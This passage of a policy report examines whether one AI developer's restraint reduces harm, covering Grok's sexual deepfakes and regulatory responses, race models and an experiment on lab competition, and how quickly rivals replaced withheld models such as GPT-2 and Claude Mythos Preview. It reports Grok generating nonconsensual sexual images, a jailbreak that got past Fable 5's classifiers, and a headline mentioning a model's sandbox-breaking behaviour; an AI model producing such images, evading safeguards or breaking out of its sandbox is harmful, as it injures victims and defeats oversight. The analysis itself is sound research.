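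Even with those doubts, the episode is good evidence that the other large developers' refusals had been holding down the number of sexual deepfakes. Nudify services had been on sale for years, but these obscure websites had far from fully replaced what the large developers refused to supply, so one more supplier could still make a difference. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Videos take more effort than pictures, so the comparison with Grok's pictures is rough, but Grok was free, easy to use and built into a network that people already had open.

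### How the company, app stores and payment firms responded

X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which cut the number of images sharply. The following week X said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not extend to Grok's app or website. In June a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities still on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

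The company could have acted sooner, since Grok runs on its own servers, but it had commercial reasons to wait. On 6 January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the images. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The company later tried to shift responsibility to its customers. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

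App stores and payment firms can cut off a service that ignores regulators, because few customers will seek out a product they can't easily find or pay for. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but the companies left both in place that month. They were stricter with small suppliers. After the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, identified about 100 listings for nudify apps in the two stores the same month, Apple removed 28 and Google suspended several.

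In August 2025, 47 US attorneys general had made a similar request to payment companies, asking them to stop serving sellers of deepfake pornography. The trade continued, and on 2 December 2026 Austria's Green party was still criticising Visa and Mastercard for their part in it (Grüne, 2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that the largest nudify sites relied on services from Google and the network company Cloudflare, and that at least two appeared to use an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba cannot withdraw that model from them, because users of an open-weight model can run their own copies.

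### Regulators and legislators

The governments that acted fastest blocked Grok, Indonesia on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia on 11 January. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised changes. Investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a case against X on 12 January. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a provisional finding. During the investigation, Ofcom did find that some unverified accounts could see pornography, and X fixed the fault.

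The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The investigation was still open on 3 December. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states allege that the company misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

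By December 2026 the main laws attacked different parts of the problem:

- **Publishing.** A US federal law of May 2025, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty came too late for the Grok episode.
- **Creating.** In England and Wales it has been a crime since February 2026 to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to. Britain also has a 48-hour removal rule.
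- **Supplying the tool.** The EU's addition to Article 5 has applied since 2 December 2026.

The Commission's original November 2025 proposal for the EU amendment contained no such ban. Legislators added it after the Grok episode, so the scandal probably sped it up. Even so, the ban did not take effect until 11 months after the images peaked.

On that day, Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested the ten most visited nudify sites. Nine were still reachable from Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about one in six of their visits worldwide. To avoid harming anyone, they uploaded a realistic picture of a woman who does not exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites' main safeguard was a tick-box asking users to confirm consent, which most voice-cloning companies also used.

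This first-day test can't prove that every site broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture was not identifiable. Mantzarlis therefore wants regulators to inspect how sites process photographs or to allow tests with pictures that volunteers donate. But the authorities were not ready. Austria had not named its authority, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The only site that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

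On the first day, the Commission started with companies it can reach, asking Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding these tools. British experience suggests this is sensible. Ofcom has imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers under Britain's online safety law, but only two providers have paid, a total of £135,000. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) explains that many of the others are overseas and that some set up their companies to avoid enforcement. Those fines cover every kind of breach, but European regulators had the same difficulty with Clearview.

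Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had. She has a point about X, since the Digital Services Act already applied to it. Enforcing the act would have done less about nudify sites because, as Shultz and colleagues observe, its strictest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore.

| Route | What it did | How fast | What remained available |
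|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers refuse | Kept explicit deepfakes out of most popular products | Mostly from launch | Nudify services, some on open-weight models |
| xAI restricts Grok | Cut the flood of public images on X | 8 days after the surge, then about two weeks | Grok's app and website |
| Blocks and investigations | Pressed X to change Grok | Blocks in under two weeks, investigations open after 10 months or more | X and Grok |
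| EU ban on tools | Made supply without safeguards illegal | 11 months after the surge | Nine of the ten largest sites on the first day |
| Market discovery | Found heavy demand for the images, while app stores removed some sellers | Removals followed outside pressure | Sites with 38 million visits a month worldwide |

### Why these cases cannot rank the routes

The three routes affected one another. X tightened its rules in mid-January, after two countries blocked Grok, Britain opened its investigation and newspapers covered the images for two weeks. Any of these could have been decisive, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in images was due to the company's restraint and how much to the threat of law. Facebook likewise retreated from face recognition after a $650 million settlement.

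Both cases are also famous because restraint failed in public. If a company withheld something and nobody else built it, journalists would have no scandal to investigate, and there would probably be no record of the decision. Choosing well-known cases therefore makes replacement look more common than it is. Small teams could also build both tools cheaply, so these cases are weak evidence about a model that costs billions of dollars to train.

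Both cases are also a hard test for markets because, as with voice cloning, the victims are not the customers.

The EU's ban allows a cleaner test than any so far. Researchers could compare monthly visits to the same ten sites from EU countries and from similar countries without a ban, starting from the October figures. They would need to account for Europeans who use a VPN, as many Italians seem to have done in 2023, and for new sites that replace those on the list.

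## How rivals respond to one developer's restraint in race models and experiments

The face-search and deepfake cases show what rivals did, but not what they would have done if nobody had held back. Economists study that comparison with formal models, changing one developer's behaviour and working out how the others would react. A model's results follow from its assumptions, so it can't predict what a real lab will do, but it can show which facts determine whether *i*, the term for rivals' reactions in the earlier formula, is positive or negative.

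### Private gains and shared risk

In AI race models, a developer keeps most of the gain from arriving early but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving a month faster earns a lab $1.5 billion but adds $3 billion in expected losses from a catastrophe, split equally among three labs. The lab gains $1.5 billion and bears $1 billion of the losses, so it speeds up. If all three labs do this, each gains $1.5 billion and bears $3 billion, which leaves each $1.5 billion worse off. Economists call the losses that fall on others an externality, and pollution is the usual example. These figures exclude the public's losses, which would add to the total.

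*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner takes, the more likely a disaster becomes. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if this is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The enmity between teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero.

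All the teams in this model choose at once, so no team can hold back first and see how the others react.

### When a lab accepts a month's delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines one lab's restraint directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Each puts another 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three put 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

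Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, although it also means spending longer at each level. Gan measures the net benefit as the value of a month, which is the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. Hazard is risk that adds up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year produces about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least:

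**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

- **N** is the number of labs, here 3.
- **r** is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. It measures how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later.
- **κ** (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early, here 0.075 a month. A head start of one month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a head start of a year multiplies them by about 2.5.
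- **π** is the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, here 0.5. The other half consists of stakes that the labs keep whoever wins, as long as no catastrophe happens.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab loses and gains by delaying a month. It loses *r* because its payoff arrives later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its chance of winning falls. The gain is a lower hazard, but only in its own development, which carries one *N*th of the industry's total. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the formula.

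With Gan's numbers, *Nr* is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and κ(*N* − 1)π is 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The total is 8.25%, which the paper rounds to 8.3% a month. If a rule sets one speed for every lab, the threshold falls to *r*, or 0.25%, because the rule reduces hazard at all three labs and one of them still wins the prize whatever the speed. A racing lab therefore rejects a month of delay that would remove less than 8.3% of hazard, while the three labs acting together would accept any month that removed at least 0.25%.

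Most of the 8.25% comes from competition for the prize, but the shared hazard matters more than its small share suggests, because labs race at 50% only when both are present. If the prize no longer depended on speed, labs would cut capability research to 0.33% of their computing power. If they still competed for the prize but each bore all the hazard from its own research, they would cut it to 3.1%.

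### One lab slows down alone

Gan then holds one lab at a low share of capability research and works out how the other two would respond. The lowest share in the table, 0.06%, is what the labs would choose under a common rule. If no lab slows down, all three put 50% into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all slow to that share | Part of the common rule's gain |
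|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down, but only part of the way, and their slowdown accounts for a small part of the reduction in risk. If they had stayed at 50%, Gan's hazard formula implies that one lab's near-total halt would still have reduced the risk from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by another four percentage points.

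In the earlier formula, the first 14 points are *h*(1 − *s*) and the last four are *i*. Replacement, *s*, is zero because Gan gives each lab its own fixed supply of computing power. In practice, rivals might hire the restrained lab's researchers, rent the data centres it no longer needed, and win its customers and spend the revenue on training their next models. Any of this would reduce the 14 points. The result also depends heavily on assuming that each lab creates a third of the hazard. A lab that created a tenth would achieve much less by stopping.

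The restrained lab finishes the takeoff period after 69 months, while its rivals finish after about 20. Under Gan's contest formula, its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 80. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%, but its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would therefore leave it to another lab to show restraint first.

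The common rule's 6% also requires delaying the end of the takeoff period by more than four years beyond the racing pace. If the delay could be at most 12 months, the rule's best possible result would be 47%, only ten points better than the 57% from a near-total halt by one lab.

### When restraint makes rivals speed up

Smaller acts of restraint can backfire. When one lab slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win. The rival then has a reason to slow down, because it has more to lose from a catastrophe. But while its chance of winning is below one half, a little extra speed also raises that chance by more than before, which gives it a reason to speed up.

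Gan shows that, with *N* labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake that each lab keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be more than three times each lab's stake, and with four labs more than eight times. In Gan's main case, three labs compete for a prize exactly three times the stake, so a very small act of restraint by one has no effect on the others.

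Restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are few labs and the winner takes most of the value. But a large prize also makes labs race harder to begin with. If arriving early mattered half as much (κ/2), racing labs would put only 8% of their computing power into capability research and the risk would be 49%, which is lower than the risk when one lab nearly stops.

Labs in the model can also cancel out part of a safety measure's benefit by speeding up. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set their speed. For the same reason, voluntary safety audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model.

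If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Real open-weight releases are much less open than this, because developers release models late and keep some research private. They also can't stop foreign rivals from using what they publish.

### How much the numbers can bear

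Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, not as estimates. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ to make racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race that hard.

Gan also reports a case with a 25% risk at full speed. Here a racing lab accepts a month of delay if it removes at least 1.7% of hazard, which is about seven times the threshold under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the previous case. The common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%. If one lab slowed to the common rule's pace while the other two kept racing at the same speed, the risk would fall to about 18.5%, which is roughly 31% of the rule's gain. One lab's share of the gain is similar at both levels of risk, but the gain is much smaller in this case.

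Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%. At those levels, discounting and the externality alone would push labs past 50%, so the model cannot reproduce the assumed race with any positive value of κ.

The most important unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the time people live with dangerous models, and in Gan's scenario even a common rule would not slow development. Anyone who thinks a lone slowdown is worthwhile must therefore believe that people will use the time well, as with the banks that had to replace voice identification.

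### How long a leader can pause

Gan's three labs start level, but a lab that is already ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower, and much of the reasoning also applies to two companies. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes longer than you would expect from the size of the lead.

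Suppose that, when the leader stops, the follower gets *u* times as much progress from learning as from its own research. If its own research continues at a steady speed, the ratio of the time it needs to catch up to the original lead is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. If learning provides four times as much progress as research, the ratio is about 2, so a leader six months ahead can pause for about a year before the follower catches up. If they provide equal amounts, the ratio is 1.4, and the leader can pause for a little over eight months.

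Gan's main case has a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, so the 12 months is an assumption. For it to hold in the model, the follower must get about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. That case is probably closer to competition between the largest American labs, so a lab that leads the others by six months should not count on having a year before they catch up.

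A leader that slows without stopping can also lose its lead. In Gan's main case, it must put about 0.86% of its computing power into capability research to be sure of staying ahead. Three labs under a common rule would choose only 0.06%, so a country that imposed such a rule on its own labs could fall behind a foreign follower.

Gan also finds that a pause by the leader alone can be almost as effective as a joint one. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses capability research for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and 27% if both pause. The leader alone therefore achieves about 96% of the gain from a joint pause, whereas the restrained lab in the three-lab model achieved 27% of the gain.

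This is because the leader still finishes first after its pause, and Gan assumes that the danger then ends everywhere, for example because the winner can protect the world from the follower's AI. If each country's development instead remains dangerous until it finishes, pausing achieves very little. Even a joint pause of 24 months then leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under Gan's assumption. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead makes most sense to someone who accepts something like that assumption or expects others to use the delay to prepare.

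A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain over time because computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader would have less and less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32.

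### Models in which rivals follow

Restraint looks more promising in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. The race becomes safer, and every firm can end up better off.

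This model's results probably differ from those of Gan's three-lab model partly because firms make different use of the resources they take away from speed. In this model, a firm that slows down puts those resources into safety, so it and the rivals that follow it become safer at once. Gan's labs keep their safety research fixed and use the freed computing power to serve customers.

How rivals respond to a developer's promise of restraint depends on whether the promise is convincing. A rival that had slowed down because of Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause would have made a mistake, since Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026. Contracts, outside inspectors or a law could make such a promise more credible, but only a law would clearly stop a company from changing its mind.

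Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also explain why a firm might race even if it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part, so by dropping out it would give up its chance of winning and still face much of the danger. This happens when the number of firms exceeds a threshold. The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety.

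Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of what that knowledge can handle. The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is:

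- **Low danger.** Racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Permanent pacing is not.
- **Intermediate danger.** Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **High danger.** Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slowed.

The boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how much its rival's capability lowers it. In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The danger of racing, which they express as a single average hazard, is 0.9. This lies between the boundaries, so both outcomes are possible.

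In that example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, slowing earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing from the start, so it doesn't slow. If the rival is willing to pace, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety for both. A very small loss can keep two firms in a dangerous race that neither wants. The leader's decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. The model doesn't explain how two racing firms would come to expect restraint from each other, though a public slowdown might be one way.

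A threat can also keep the firms pacing. Each firm paces only as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race forever. Gan's three labs can't use this threat, because each chooses one research share for the whole period and can't respond to the others.

But the threat works only if a firm can see that its rival has broken away. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms keep new models secret for some time before releasing them. When the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay. Over much of the intermediate range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. If OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, as insiders said in November 2026, this condition may already be hard to meet.

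In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information weakens restraint. With two teams, and μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn each other's skill. Each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to take fewer precautions. Information supports restraint only when firms have later chances to respond.

In some models, no side has a reason to hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares acting now with waiting, so even enormous harm deters nobody. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

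| Model | What one side's restraint does | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | A large cut makes rivals slow partly, and a small one may make them speed up | Labs start level and choose one speed for the whole period |
| Gan, on a leader and a follower | A leader's 12-month pause removes most of the risk | The danger ends when the leader finishes |
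| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down | Rivals believe the commitment |
| Fudenberg and Koh | At intermediate danger, it lasts if the rival is also willing to pace | Firms can see and answer each other's moves |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The catastrophe gives neither side a reason to wait | Its cost cancels out of each side's choice |

AI labs release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so a model that lets firms respond to each other over time is more realistic than one that fixes their speed for the whole race. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, fewer than compete at the frontier today. In a larger group, one firm that always raced could keep the danger high for everyone and give the others a reason to stop pacing themselves.

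### An experiment on racing

These models assume that firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online and based their main analysis on 338 of them. Participants played rival companies in two-player races, and in each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

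Choosing Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

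Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of a setback that would wipe out a winning or tied player's earnings. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose it every time. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The prize was so large that a small lead was worth a considerable risk. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player in the 90% group could choose Unsafe once in a nine-round race and win all 100 points instead of 50, with only a 10% chance of losing everything. Unsurprisingly, people in every group often chose Unsafe.

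Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, and found no evidence that it did. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The regressions and discussion support this result, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

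Their other findings come from analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest is that people responded to their opponent's last move. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two people who both like Unsafe will seem to copy each other. When the player's own last choice had been Safe, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 in a model that allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, compared with 1.9 without that allowance. The 1.3 result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

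The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

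If people tend to match a rival's last move, a developer's restraint could encourage its rivals to show restraint too, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. But the experiment can't show that this would happen between companies. Participants were anonymous, played for perhaps ten rounds and didn't answer to staff, investors or regulators. A company can also spend months studying a rival's decision before it responds.

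The experiment also left out the main feature of the race models, which is that one player's risk-taking can cause a catastrophe for everyone. A player's risky choices endangered only that player's own earnings. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe. Because every player had a rival, the results can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

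A closer test would make the setback hit both players. It would also pair some participants with a computer that always chose Safe, without telling them so in advance. Comparing them with participants whose computer opponent chose at random would show whether one side's steady restraint makes people more careful or leads them to exploit it to win.

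## When others supply what one developer withheld

Gan's three-lab model assumes a replacement rate, *s*, of zero, but real rates vary widely. OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Defense Department within hours, but nobody offered the face search that Google had withheld until about five years later.

To measure how quickly others replace what a developer withheld, researchers need to know when the developer withheld it and when outsiders could get something comparable. It also matters who could get the substitute and what people did in the meantime.

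### Text, images and voices

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with a page of plausible text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were the first to publish a model of the same size, on 22 August, and it performed about as well. They worked from OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, Wired reported at the time. The delay was therefore a little over six months.

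OpenAI used that time to let university researchers study the model and to build a detector that recognised about 95% of its output. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the earlier formula, *h* may have been so small that the delay prevented little harm whatever *s* was.

Something similar happened with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022, admitted people from a waiting list and restricted violent, sexual and political pictures. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which ran on a good home computer. Stability's chief executive said training cost about $600,000. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release.

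The substitute, Stable Diffusion, came four and a half months later and was less safe than the original. It had a filter against sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code. They could then use the model for any request, including those OpenAI would have refused.

The public could already clone voices when OpenAI announced that it was withholding Voice Engine. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened its voice cloner to the public 14 months earlier, in January 2023.

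### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals had anything like it. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, alongside roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

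Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI later combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, so the lower end of Anthropic's forecast looked reasonable.

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, a difference of one means very little. OpenAI could hardly have built such a model in response to the announcement, so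 it must have been close to the same capability already.

But OpenAI restricted access too. It put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to defenders it had vetted through its Trusted Access programme. Anthropic's lead therefore ended after 23 days, but that does not mean criminals could then get what it had withheld. A bank outside Project Glasswing could apply to OpenAI for a substitute, while a criminal would have faced much the same barrier at both companies.

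### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about eight weeks. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, the ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. Checking the reports also takes work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 of the reports that VulnCheck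 examined. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and that six were minor, and had not yet assessed the rest.

The ledger probably understates what defenders achieved. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger may also leave out flaws that companies such as Apple and Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude models during the year had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

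Even so, there were too few people to check and repair software, as Anthropic had acknowledged in June. A longer head start would have helped only as much as those people could use it.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But early repair would also keep exploitation low. There was more cause for concern in the autumn, when a run of critical flaws became public and people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a newly published flaw isn't an attack, and the number of published flaws rises partly because defenders are looking harder.

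### Public and vetted versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. It released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be an attempt to copy the model, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners, had no such safeguards on cybersecurity.

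Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without one. If that was right, *s* was close to 1 for this ability, and withdrawing one model would prevent almost nothing.

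About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Their point about China was weaker than their point about defenders, because AISI found GLM-5.2 only about as good at short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was still selling the newer Opus 4.8. Both suspended models were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

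Anthropic has kept both versions since. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Business customers outside those programmes can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This route restricts how customers use the model rather than which customers can use it.

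In early tests, the public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards just as strong. When safeguards block fewer legitimate requests, customers have less reason to look for a substitute.

OpenAI has also kept vetting users. It announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, on 5 November, and invites defenders to apply for trusted access (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). In early December, two of OpenAI's general models beat the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). By then, Anthropic no longer had the lead it had expected to last at least six months.

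### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

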